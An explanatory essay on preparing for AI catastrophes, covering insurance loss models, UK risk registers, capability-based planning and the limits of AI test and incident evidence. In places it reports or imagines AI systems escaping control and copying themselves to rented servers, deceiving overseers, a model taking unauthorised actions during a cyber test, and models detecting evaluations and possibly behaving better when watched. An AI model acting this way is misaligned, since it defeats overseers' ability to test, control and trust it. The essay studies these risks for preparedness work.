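Adding a detail to a story can lower its probability but never raise it. Suppose a region has a 1% chance per year of a two-day power cut. If a quarter of such power cuts happen in winter and half of those begin at night, the yearly chance of one that begins on a winter night is about 0.13%. But a reader who has pictured nurses in a dark, freezing hospital may well find the longer story more believable.

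In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

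Carlsmith's six steps have roughly the opposite problem. Multiplying separate estimates for each step of a long chain may give too low a number, while judging the whole story at once may give one that is too high. It is therefore worth doing both and asking why the answers differ.

Defenders of detailed scenarios can reply that an improbable scenario can still test a plan. If the electricity company finds that it can't reach its repair crews when the phones fail, it has found a real weakness, even if the scenario that exposed it is unlikely. This reply is convincing for weaknesses that many disasters would expose. It is weaker when the fix is expensive and only helps in one scenario, because the company then needs to know how likely that scenario is.

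### Rehearsing the disaster

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle a real emergency sit together while an organiser reveals the events in stages and asks what each of them would do. An exercise for the electricity company might begin with an alarm at 2 a.m. At 3 a.m. some substations stop responding, and at 4 a.m. the phone system fails. The security team and the operators might discover that each expects the other to disconnect the control network, a misunderstanding the company could fix in an afternoon. However, nobody touches any equipment, so the company would need a practical drill to find out whether the crews could close the switches by hand.

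Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely cause was a large cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

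Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. This shows that they take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence of how large the danger is, because Axios gave neither probabilities nor a definition of "major".

The planning Curi describes is also mostly political. The companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster, so they concentrate on educating members of Congress. The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI, but would struggle because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can already download many of the models. This may be sensible preparation for a company, but it would not restore water supplies after a disaster.

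Showing that an exercise finds gaps is much easier than showing that it improves the response to a real disaster. The electricity company could at least repeat its exercise after a year, with a new story and different staff on duty, and compare how long it takes someone to disconnect the network. Curi's report mentions no safeguard or shutdown procedure that an AI company changed because of its exercises.

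Researchers have also used role-play to measure how much AI helps attackers. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND study in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. That result is from 2024, so it is a poor guide to current models, and Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might have found something deadlier with more time.

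### From a story to a yearly loss

Carpenter and colleagues want to combine scenario writing with the work of underwriters, the insurance specialists who estimate how often losses occur and how large they are. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Analysts who rely only on the first group tend to assume that nothing worse can happen. Writing scenarios moves events from the third group to the second, where underwriters can estimate them.

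Their procedure has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit organisation or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate community of underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters observe real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
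5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes a new story, and the process repeats for as long as another round seems worth the cost.

Disaster scenarios have to be specific. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people travel in the contaminated carriages. A useful scenario also includes at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss. In this example, the AI company could have detected the request and alerted the security services, who could then have watched the laboratories.

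For the calculation, Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. The total loss over a period is

total loss = Z1 + Z2 + … + ZN

where N is the number of catastrophes in the period and each Z is the cost of one of them. Both are random. On average, the loss per year is the number of events per year multiplied by the mean loss per event.

In an invented example, a certain kind of AI-assisted attack happens once in 50 years on average. It costs $1 billion in 99% of cases and $1 trillion in the other 1%.

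| Loss per event | Share of events | Contribution to the mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 99% | $0.99 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion |
| All events | 100% | $10.99 billion |

Dividing $10.99 billion by 50 gives an average loss of about $220 million a year. The trillion-dollar attacks happen only once in 5,000 years, but they account for 91% of that average.

Past losses would be misleading in this case. There is a 96% chance that 200 years of records would contain no trillion-dollar attack. An analyst who relied on those records would probably estimate the average annual loss at around $20 million, 11 times too low. This is the best argument for asking underwriters to consider events that haven't happened.

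But the estimate then depends almost entirely on how common they think the worst case is. If they assumed that 0.1% of attacks cost $1 trillion, the average loss would be $40 million a year. At 5%, it would be about $1 billion a year. They could not use claims records to determine which percentage is right.

### What the model assumes

The model treats attacks as independent, so an attack today doesn't change the chance of another tomorrow. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks are more likely to come in clusters, for example after criminals discover a new flaw. If the attacks in the invented example came in bursts of five every 250 years instead of one every 50, the yearly average would still be $220 million, but an insurer with enough money to pay for one attack might go bankrupt after the second.

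Insurers already worry about many losses arriving together, which they call "aggregation". A specialist named Berninger told the magazine Actuarial Review that language models don't hit a thousand organisations at once, as a failure at a shared supplier might. But if they let an attacker go from 10 attacks a week to 100, the effect could start to look similar.

Another assumption, which matters for catastrophes, is that the mean loss is finite. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of attacks cost $1 billion, 9% cost $10 billion, 0.9% cost $100 billion and 0.1% cost $1 trillion. Each of the first three levels contributes $0.9 billion to the mean and the last contributes $1 billion, for a total of $3.7 billion. If a tenth of the trillion-dollar attacks cost $10 trillion instead, the mean rises to $4.6 billion, and every further level of the same kind adds another $0.9 billion. The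 mean keeps rising as levels are added, so someone has to decide how large the largest possible loss is, and for AI that is one of the main points of dispute.

The model also covers only sudden losses. It excludes gradual harm, such as engineers losing their skills over time.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't write scenarios will underestimate the risk, but they measure the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate. Suppose the underwriters put the loss from imagined attacks at $200 million a year, and an analyst who writes no scenarios accounts for only a quarter of that, or $50 million. By the paper's measure, her estimate is $150 million too low. But if the true figure is $20 million, her estimate is $30 million too high and the underwriters' is $180 million too high. The paper allows for random errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes that they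 cancel out on average. This assumption can't be checked, because nobody observes the imagined attacks.

It is also unclear what the underwriters should assign a frequency to. The chance that a terrorist will follow the subway story exactly, on that morning and on those five lines, is practically zero. The chance of any attack of that general type is more useful. But the model adds up the types, so they must not overlap. An attack on the power grid that also stopped the trains would fit two of the paper's example categories, energy systems and critical infrastructure, so an agency could easily count it twice.

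The separation between writers and underwriters is the most attractive part of the design. Writers have an incentive to make a story frightening, but an underwriter who did not write it can call it far-fetched. If the writers invent a $10 trillion disaster and the underwriters give it one chance in 100,000 per year, it adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss, whereas one chance in 100 would add $100 billion. Carpenter and colleagues show that this separation protects against panic if the underwriters' judgement improves as the stories become more extreme. Their judgement may not improve in this way, because they get most of their practice from ordinary losses.

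Publishing the stories could also backfire. Criminals might learn from them, and Carpenter and colleagues note that a misaligned AI system might prefer kinds of harm that people have not yet imagined. They suggest keeping some stories secret, although this would make it harder for outsiders to improve them.

Carpenter and colleagues do not report testing the procedure on AI scenarios. They say the best way to find out whether it has much value is to try it.

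### Pricing attacks that have not happened

Terrorism insurance has used part of this idea for years. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States created a programme in which insurers and the government share the cost of very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016, and as part of this "data call" it asks them to estimate what they would lose in an imaginary attack. One scenario placed a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta and specified the wind, so that each insurer could work out which of its customers were in the contaminated area.

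*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government set up a similar exercise for AI. The paper describes the scenario in the 2026 data call, in which terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware. The insurers estimate property damage, economic losses and disability claims, then work out who would pay. In an invented example, an insurer with a $500 million loss might pay the first $100 million and 20% of the rest, $180 million in total, leaving the government to pay the other $320 million.

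Participation in the programme has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers in this market, and at least 90% respond. More than 700 companies probably took part in 2017, compared with 57 in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues point out that war games about AI already exist, including RAND exercises on loss of control, but don't produce systematic estimates of losses.

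These scenarios may be too small to represent an AI disaster, which could be global, set off other disasters and have no clear end. A data call describes one attack in one place, and the 2026 scenario limits the damage by assuming that the cloud service returns within a week. Carpenter and colleagues accept this concern but argue that the parts of such a disaster would still be familiar. Insurers can estimate the cost of a long power cut or an epidemic whether or not AI caused it, and the results could be used in larger estimates. This is a good reason to start with disasters of moderate size. It doesn't help with a permanent loss of control over AI, because insurers might no longer exist to pay the claims.

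Some people doubt that insurance can work for AI risk. A reader commented under the essay that insurers had already considered it and refused to cover it. Carpenter and colleagues reply that terrorism seemed uninsurable in late 2001, yet terrorism insurance is now a thriving industry. But that industry grew up with a government promise to pay most of the losses above a threshold, so its success doesn't show that insurers can price extreme attacks on their own. Carrier Management (2026) reports that McGavick, a keynote speaker, said possible cyber catastrophes were likewise too large for the industry's finances and would need government support. A data call could still be useful without such a promise, because the government would learn the size of the losses it might have to cover.

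Others fear that a yearly official disaster scenario would spread panic and hold back useful technology. Carpenter and colleagues expect the opposite, because underwriters would play down the least plausible scenarios. However, under the existing data call, insurers mainly estimate what an attack would cost if it happened, so they have no opportunity to call it unlikely. The precedent therefore covers the size of the loss but not its frequency, which is harder to estimate for AI.

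The figures also include only what insurers would count. The Atlanta scenario covers damaged property, interrupted business and, within workers' compensation, only medical expenses. In a three-week power cut, many of the dead would be patients at home or in hospital, and most of them would not appear in such a total. An AI version would need a separate count of deaths. Insurers could supply it for the people they insure, and health authorities would have to estimate it for everyone else.

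## How can governments prepare without knowing which disaster is likely?

Insurers can estimate the cost of a hypothetical attack without knowing how often such attacks will happen, but governments with limited budgets still have to decide which disasters to prepare for. Many start from a national risk register, a list of threats that officials rank by likelihood and impact.

### How the UK ranks threats

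The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The government department responsible for each risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it. According to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this scenario should be challenging but still plausible, so that nobody compares the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

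The department then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. Impact has seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. The table combines the likelihood scale from the 2026 guide with an older scale for deaths from *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which the researcher Sam Hilton submitted to a parliamentary inquiry.

| Score | Chance that it happens within the period | Deaths (older scale) |
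|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

The period for scoring likelihood is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for attacks, because attackers' plans and methods change faster. This affects the ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that a storm and a cyberattack each have a 2% chance per year of causing the same long power cut. The storm has a 9.6% chance within five years and scores 4 for likelihood, while the attack has a 4% chance within two years and scores 3.

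The impact scale is a bigger problem for catastrophes because it stops at 5. Hilton calculates that COVID-19 would have scored 7 or 8 if the scale had continued in the same steps. On the older scale, a power cut that killed 5,000 people would get the same score as an engineered virus that killed 2.5 million.

### AI as a chronic risk

The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK Government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually harms the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 chronic risks separately from the acute ones. Departments must show how chronic risks such as AI could make acute risks worse.

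This works quite well for AI-assisted attacks on the power grid, because the department responsible for power cuts can plan for them whatever the cause. It works less well for an AI system that escapes its developer's control and copies itself to rented servers. That would be an acute emergency, but the register may not contain an existing risk that it would make worse. When a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control, the minister did not promise that it would. He replied, in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the science and technology department's separate AI risk register already includes such scenarios.

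Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the national assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a likelihood below one in 100,000 per year. Official documents support only part of this. The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) confirms that officials selected risks for the 2019 assessment by their likelihood within two years, but the 2026 guide uses a two-year period only for attacks. The one-in-100,000 limit comes from Hilton, who had interviewed a dozen civil servants. The guide's explanation of the method doesn't mention this limit, and its lowest likelihood band covers anything below 0.2%, though the classified assessment may have such a limit.

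For AI, the short horizon probably matters more than the limit. Most published estimates of catastrophic AI risk are far above the limit of one in 100,000. But suppose (again with invented numbers) that a disaster has almost no chance of happening in the next five years and a 10% chance in the five years after that. It would get the lowest likelihood score today, even if preparing for it took six years. Hilton also objects that a limit only makes sense if officials can estimate the likelihood reasonably well, which they can't do for new technologies.

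### The influenza plan

Before COVID-19, officials believed that other governments regarded the UK's risk assessment as a "gold standard". An influenza pandemic had been at the top of the UK's risk register since 2008, but officials expected other new diseases to be much less dangerous. The opening speaker in a House of Lords (2023) debate recalled being told that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths, whereas about 211,000 people had died by the time of the debate.

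The government's pandemic plan was specific to influenza and gave officials few options. Hilton found that it covered isolating the sick and possibly closing schools, but included little else about slowing the spread of a disease and nothing about lockdowns. The focus on influenza also affected stockpiles and vaccine development. Mengesha and colleagues add that the preparations did not anticipate people without symptoms spreading the virus.

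The ranking was partly right, since a pandemic was one of the greatest dangers. The mistake was to prepare for only one version of it. Better estimates would also have helped. Hilton points to academic papers from 2017 warning that pandemics other than influenza could kill millions, although the civil servants he interviewed still thought their estimates had been reasonable at the time. So the case is good evidence against relying on a single scenario, but weaker evidence against using probabilities at all.

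Registers also tend to reflect the most recent disaster. The UK added volcanic ash to its register in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland disrupted air travel, although evidence of the danger dated back to the 1700s. The 2026 edition has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. This is a serious weakness when preparing for AI catastrophes, because the first one could be very large.

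The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that, since the pandemic, the government has widened its planning to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. Officials are also considering several scenarios for each risk instead of one, and changes to the method are due from 2027. In 2026 they assessed all 23 of the government's capabilities for responding to a crisis, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the results. However, the assessment still measures preparedness against the reasonable worst-case scenarios, so it can miss a weakness that only a different kind of disaster would expose.

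### Planning under deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty means people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on how the system works. AI catastrophes are a clear example, since even forecasters with good records on short-term questions disagree about them. In the 2000s, researchers developed methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, and planners have used them for American defence, banking supervision and Dutch flood protection.

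Under deep uncertainty, planners start with the possible measures, test each one against many different futures, and look for measures that work acceptably in most of them. Conventional planners instead predict what will happen and then choose the best response.

Suppose the electricity company can afford only one of two measures (all numbers are invented). Software that recognises one particular AI model's attacks would prevent 90% of the damage from those attacks, but none of the damage from other power cuts. Spare equipment and crews trained to close switches by hand would prevent 40% of the damage from any long power cut, including one caused by a storm. The software is better only if that AI model accounts for more than 44% of the expected damage (40 ÷ 90). The company may not know the exact share, but it can probably agree that no single model accounts for that much, and so choose the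 spare equipment and trained crews.

The other part of the approach is to revise the plan when agreed warning signs appear. Hilton praises the flood plan for the Thames Estuary, which planners designed to adapt to different rates of sea-level rise. For AI, a government could now draft the legal powers for an emergency shutdown and commit to funding a permanent response team once AI agents can break into a realistic copy of a power company's network without human help. Agreeing on the sign beforehand leaves less room for argument when the team has to be funded.

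Warning signs are less reliable for AI than for floods. Sea levels rise over decades, which leaves time to build a barrier, but AI systems can gain dangerous abilities within months. If it takes 18 months to train a response team, a sign that appears six months before the first attack comes a year too late. Governments therefore need to start the slowest preparations before the evidence is clear.

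### Four threats and 32 combinations

Mengesha and colleagues apply these ideas to AI emergencies in a paper written for a policy programme at Arcadia Impact and published in August 2026. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different disasters, rather than which disaster is most likely.

They chose four classes of threat and described each with three features, each of which has two possible values.

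| Threat | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many actors have the AI | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun to improve itself repeatedly |
| Concentration of power | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does | The actor is or is not authorised to use the AI this way | AI acts alone or a human approves the action |
| Biological harm | Intended or not | Authorised or not | Few or many actors have the AI |
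| Cyber harm | Intended or not | Few or many actors have the AI | AI acts alone or a human approves the action |

Three features with two values each give eight combinations per class, so four classes give 32. The criminals' power cut, for example, is a cyber scenario with intended harm, a widely available model and human approval. If the electricity company's own AI agent shut down a substation by mistake, the harm would be unintended and the AI would have acted without human approval. A planner who thinks only of criminals would miss that combination, but listing all 32 would reveal it.

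The team looked for published scenarios to fit the combinations and, where several fitted, chose the more severe. The paper counts 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations appear to have none.

They also listed 65 response capabilities. Each consists of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment", which would mean cutting off an AI system that people are already using. For every capability and scenario, a rater answers five questions:

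- Does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, the rater skips the other questions.
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Is it necessary, meaning that the response would fail without it and nothing could replace it?
- How effective is it, on a three-point scale from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis?
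- How bad are its side effects, on a three-point scale from money and effort only to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk?

The answers depend on when the government acts. An order to switch off a data centre may stop an escaped AI system that is running only there, but may be useless once copies have spread elsewhere. Raters therefore assess each action at the earliest moment when it is needed, a well-meaning government would agree to take it, and it could still reach its target.

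### Five rules for choosing

Governments have different priorities, so the ratings don't determine what a government should buy. Mengesha and colleagues offer five decision rules. A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets that rule's conditions.

| Rule | A scenario counts if the capability... |
|---|---|
| No-regret | is needed, is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects |
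| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | is at least partly effective and necessary |
| Worst-case | is at least partly effective and necessary in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Here is an invented example with two measures and four scenarios.

| Scenario | Crisis team with a named lead agency | Power to order data centres to switch off an AI model |
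|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to cut off a region's power | Partly effective, minor side effects | Ineffective, significant side effects |
| A terrorist uses AI to make a virus | Partly effective, minor side effects | Ineffective, significant side effects |
| An AI agent copies itself to rented servers | Partly effective, minor side effects | Decisive, significant side effects |
| Officials use AI to seize control of the government | Partly effective, minor side effects | Partly effective, severe side effects |

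Under the no-regret rule, the crisis team scores 100%, while the shutdown power scores 25% because it qualifies only in the third scenario. Under the decisive-only rule, the shutdown power ranks first because it still scores 25% and the crisis team scores zero. A government would set up the team if it wanted to be somewhat better prepared for every scenario, or pass a law creating the shutdown power if it wanted to be able to stop a crisis outright.

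Because the rules use conditions instead of an average, a measure's effectiveness can't make up for severe side effects. In the last scenario, the officials seizing control could use the shutdown power against their opponents, which would be unacceptable under the no-regret rule however effective the measure was.

### Results of the pilot

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and none more than twice. Mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries, both forms of coordination, ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, where mobilising institutions met the conditions in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off deployed AI systems met them in 32%, the highest score.

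If this pattern held in a larger study, a government could start with coordination before it had settled its priorities. But some of the agreement follows from how the rules are defined. In any scenario, a capability that passes the do-no-harm or decisive-only conditions also passes the no-regret conditions, and one that passes the worst-case conditions also passes the load-bearing ones. The rankings can still differ, as the decisive-only rule shows, but their similarity is weaker evidence than it would be if the five rules were independent.

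The raters thought a government would generally need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological harm and 36% for cyber harm. This difference is plausible, since governments already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres, but few have an office with staff who know how to stop an escaped AI system.

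In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were both necessary and at least partly effective. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them might be no better prepared than one with none. If a government needs 12 capabilities and each has a hypothetical 90% chance of working, all 12 will work only 28% of the time, assuming they fail independently. However, the all-or-nothing conclusion is probably too strong, because the question about necessity allows only yes or no, and a slow or incomplete containment effort might still save many lives in a real emergency.

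The scenarios that threatened human existence required every capability that the global catastrophes did, plus containment of computing power, AI models, deployed systems and infrastructure. The team identified no indispensable capability for one scenario, about a race to build advanced AI. It takes this as a sign that either its list is incomplete or an emergency response is the wrong tool for that problem.

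Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the rankings as tentative, and they are right to. There were few ratings, the raters belonged to the team that designed the method, and they often had to guess how well a government would do something that no government has tried. Only seven scenarios threatened human existence, so changing one rating could shift a worst-case score by 14 percentage points. A full study would require each rater to give up to five answers for each of at least 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario (65 × 28). Language models could do some of this work, but the team wants to check them against human experts first.

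Even a complete set of ratings would show only what a government needs, not which of those things a particular country already has, how much to spend on each, or what warning sign should prompt the spending. The team's most practical advice is that governments should name a lead agency for each type of AI crisis now and check whether they have working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. These steps are cheap and don't depend much on the exact scores. In the UK, the team found no body responsible for working out what capabilities an AI emergency would require across departments.

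### American plans for an AI emergency

An earlier review of the United States used far fewer scenarios and examined them more closely. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) considered three threats: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they described a plausible scenario, asked how the federal government could detect it and respond, and looked for gaps.

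The loss-of-control scenario shows what the extra detail adds. A company uses a new model to automate its AI research, which speeds up roughly tenfold. Tests suggest the model may soon be able to deceive its overseers and break out of the company's secure systems, but the company carries on because it fears a less careful competitor will overtake it. Some employees worry about national security and are willing to warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact.

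Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, regular government interviews with employees of AI companies, and inspectors who work inside the companies. They also recommend an AI emergency response unit, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibility between agencies. They noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks. Some of the gaps they found in 2024 may have closed since.

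Like Mengesha and colleagues, they argue that a plausible threat is enough to justify preparation, and they don't estimate probabilities. Both papers also recommend deciding in advance who is in charge. Their agreement counts for less because Mengesha and colleagues drew on the earlier paper when they compiled their list of capabilities. But the advice still seems sound, since confusion about responsibility would probably hinder the response to any emergency.

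RAND's October 2025 outline for a loss-of-control response plan covers one class of threat in depth. Mengesha and colleagues see their broader method as a supplement to this kind of work, and a government needs both. The detailed scenario reveals that an employee has nobody to call, which a rating from 1 to 3 would not show. The broader method is needed to judge whether a hotline would also be useful in a pandemic or a cyberattack, and so whether to fund it ahead of other measures.

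### Do the scenarios hide the probabilities?

A critic could object that planners who refuse to estimate probabilities still use them without admitting it. If they count every scenario equally, the result depends on which scenarios they include.

US emergency planners faced this problem in the 2000s, when they derived a national list of target capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. A measure that helped only against terrorism could therefore be useful in 80% of the scenarios, while one that helped only in the other three could be useful in just 20%. Counting the scenarios equally has the same effect as assuming that terrorism makes up four fifths of the danger, even if the planners make no such claim.

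The grid of features prevents such an obvious imbalance, but it still gives every class equal weight. Each class has eight combinations, so loss of control makes up a quarter of the total, and a measure that helps only against loss of control can't score above about 25%. That would be too low if loss of control were by far the greatest danger and too high if it were very unlikely. Choosing the more severe scenario for each combination also makes drastic measures look more useful. In its own rough check, the team found that its scenarios fit Take-Off, the fastest-progress world in *AI Scenarios 2030*, better than Slow Burn.

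Mengesha and colleagues concede that the mix of scenarios in their collection acts as a hidden set of weights, and that another team would have chosen differently. They respond that they chose the features openly and before collecting the scenarios, so critics can see what they left out. They also argue that explicit weights would bring back the predictions they are trying to avoid. The first argument is good, but the second is less convincing because planners can try several sets of weights without believing any of them.

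In the American example, suppose one measure helps in all 12 terrorism scenarios and another, equally expensive, helps in the other three. Counting scenarios favours the first by four to one. But if officials weight the scenarios by their share of the total danger, the first measure is better only if terrorism accounts for more than half. Officials who can't agree on the exact share might still agree on whether it is more than half. If they can't, they at least know which disagreement matters for the decision.

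Naming a lead agency costs little and helps in almost every scenario, so that decision hardly depends on how the scenarios are weighted. The weights matter a great deal, however, in deciding whether to build something like a standby network that would keep the government running if an AI system had taken over the normal one.

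## How good are the data, and can the models be tested?

A government needs some idea of how large the danger is to decide whether a standby network is worth its cost, though it can name a lead agency without relying on such estimates. The estimates draw on tests of AI systems, records of past incidents and expert judgement, which itself relies on the tests and records. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed the weaknesses of this evidence. Murray and Wisakanto, who developed two of the methods the paper covers, are among its co-authors, so many of its criticisms apply to its authors' own work.

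### Tests that AI systems outgrow

"Cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that an AI agent has to break into and work its way through, are among the more realistic cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had two of them in spring 2026. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The ranges could still distinguish models by success rate, but they were approaching the saturation that also limits SaferAI's benchmarks.

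Forecasts of ability go out of date just as quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities, measured by the length of the tasks that models complete reliably, were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. This change raises the implied growth in task length over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Two new models then substantially exceeded the faster rate, though it was unclear whether that was a new trend or a single jump.

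Tests also leave out real targets, for good reason. In the test where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, AISI had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began to monitor tests in real time. It could resume most of the paused tests by October 2026, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions are clearly right, but they make the tests less like a real attack, because a sealed network has no employees who might notice something odd and alert a colleague.

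For biological attacks, some stages have no test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the chances of success at successive stages, much as SaferAI does, but none of its indicators measures delivery of the weapon, so it has to assume the chance of success there. Because the stages multiply, an assumed chance that is three times too high makes the whole result three times too high, however carefully researchers measured the other stages.

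### Models that suspect a test

AISI calls testing whether a model would misbehave if it had the chance "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what it can do. One reason is that a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test.

This suspicion is now very common. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic had reported about 29% of transcripts for the earlier Mythos Preview in its main set of behavioural tests, but the two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend. Either could also be too low if it counts only what a model writes down, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of tests was "not always verbalized". According to the Institute for Security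 and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview's suspicion was most frequent in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those where a model might resist being shut down.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently, but when it does so in 96% of runs, testers have few other runs to compare with. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 runs and behaves well in all 100. Only the other four runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If it misbehaved half the time in that state, there would still be about a 6% chance of it behaving well in all four.

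### What incident records leave out

Incident records describe real events, but they are a biased sample. Criminals publish little about their operations, and what they reveal is usually about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can't report attacks they never noticed. Murray and colleagues point out that a risk model also needs data on failed attacks. In an invented example, 20 successful attacks would be a success rate of 2% if there were 1,000 attempts, but 0.2% if there were 10,000.

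The records also seldom show what AI contributed. A report may include the fact that an attacker used a chatbot, but not which steps the attacker used it for or whether the attacker could have managed without it. Workshop participants added that sources differ widely in their estimates of damage. An analyst checking a model against past losses may therefore find several incompatible figures for those losses.

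A recent attempt to build risk models from the news illustrates how hard it is to get from reports to risks. Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026), in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, took reports from the OECD's archive of AI incidents. A small language model extracted details from each one, such as the type of AI system, its purpose, the hazard and who was at risk. A program then counted how often these details occurred together and turned the counts into probabilities. For facial recognition, it gave these results for the four risk levels in the EU's AI Act:

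| Risk level | "Probability" |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 33.3% |
| High | 16.7% |
| Limited | 16.7% |
| Minimal | 33.3% |

The figures are shares of news items, so they don't mean that a facial recognition system has a one-in-three chance of doing unacceptable harm, or any harm. Shares in thirds and sixths could come from as few as six reports. To estimate a rate of harm, an analyst would need to know how many systems are in use, since two serious incidents among 1,000 systems would be a much higher rate than two among a million.

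One of the program's example rules flags a type of system for monitoring if more than 30% of the reports about it fall into the "unacceptable" category, and facial recognition exceeds that threshold. A few extra newspaper stories could push another system over the threshold even if it were no more dangerous than before. Fumagalli and colleagues merge duplicate reports of the same event, and they acknowledge that a small or biased collection of news would distort the results. The program seems useful for searching an archive, for example to find which hazards tend to appear together, but it can't recover incidents that no journalist covered.

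Developers have much better records, because a transcript contains every step an AI agent took, including the failed ones. But outsiders can't search these transcripts, and the incidents in them aren't always independent. All four serious incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts came from tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet. They are closer to one observation of a faulty set-up than to four separate observations of how models behave.

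### The disappearing baseline

SaferAI needed a baseline for cybercrime without AI, so it used mostly older data, often from the previous two to three years. Murray and colleagues argue that few attackers relied on AI in that period. They note that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the Cybench exercises in May 2024, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 5% of the BountyBench tasks in February 2025. These scores are fair evidence that AI was not yet much help with breaking into computers, but weaker evidence about fraud, because a criminal could have used GPT-4o to write convincing emails regardless of how well it could hack.

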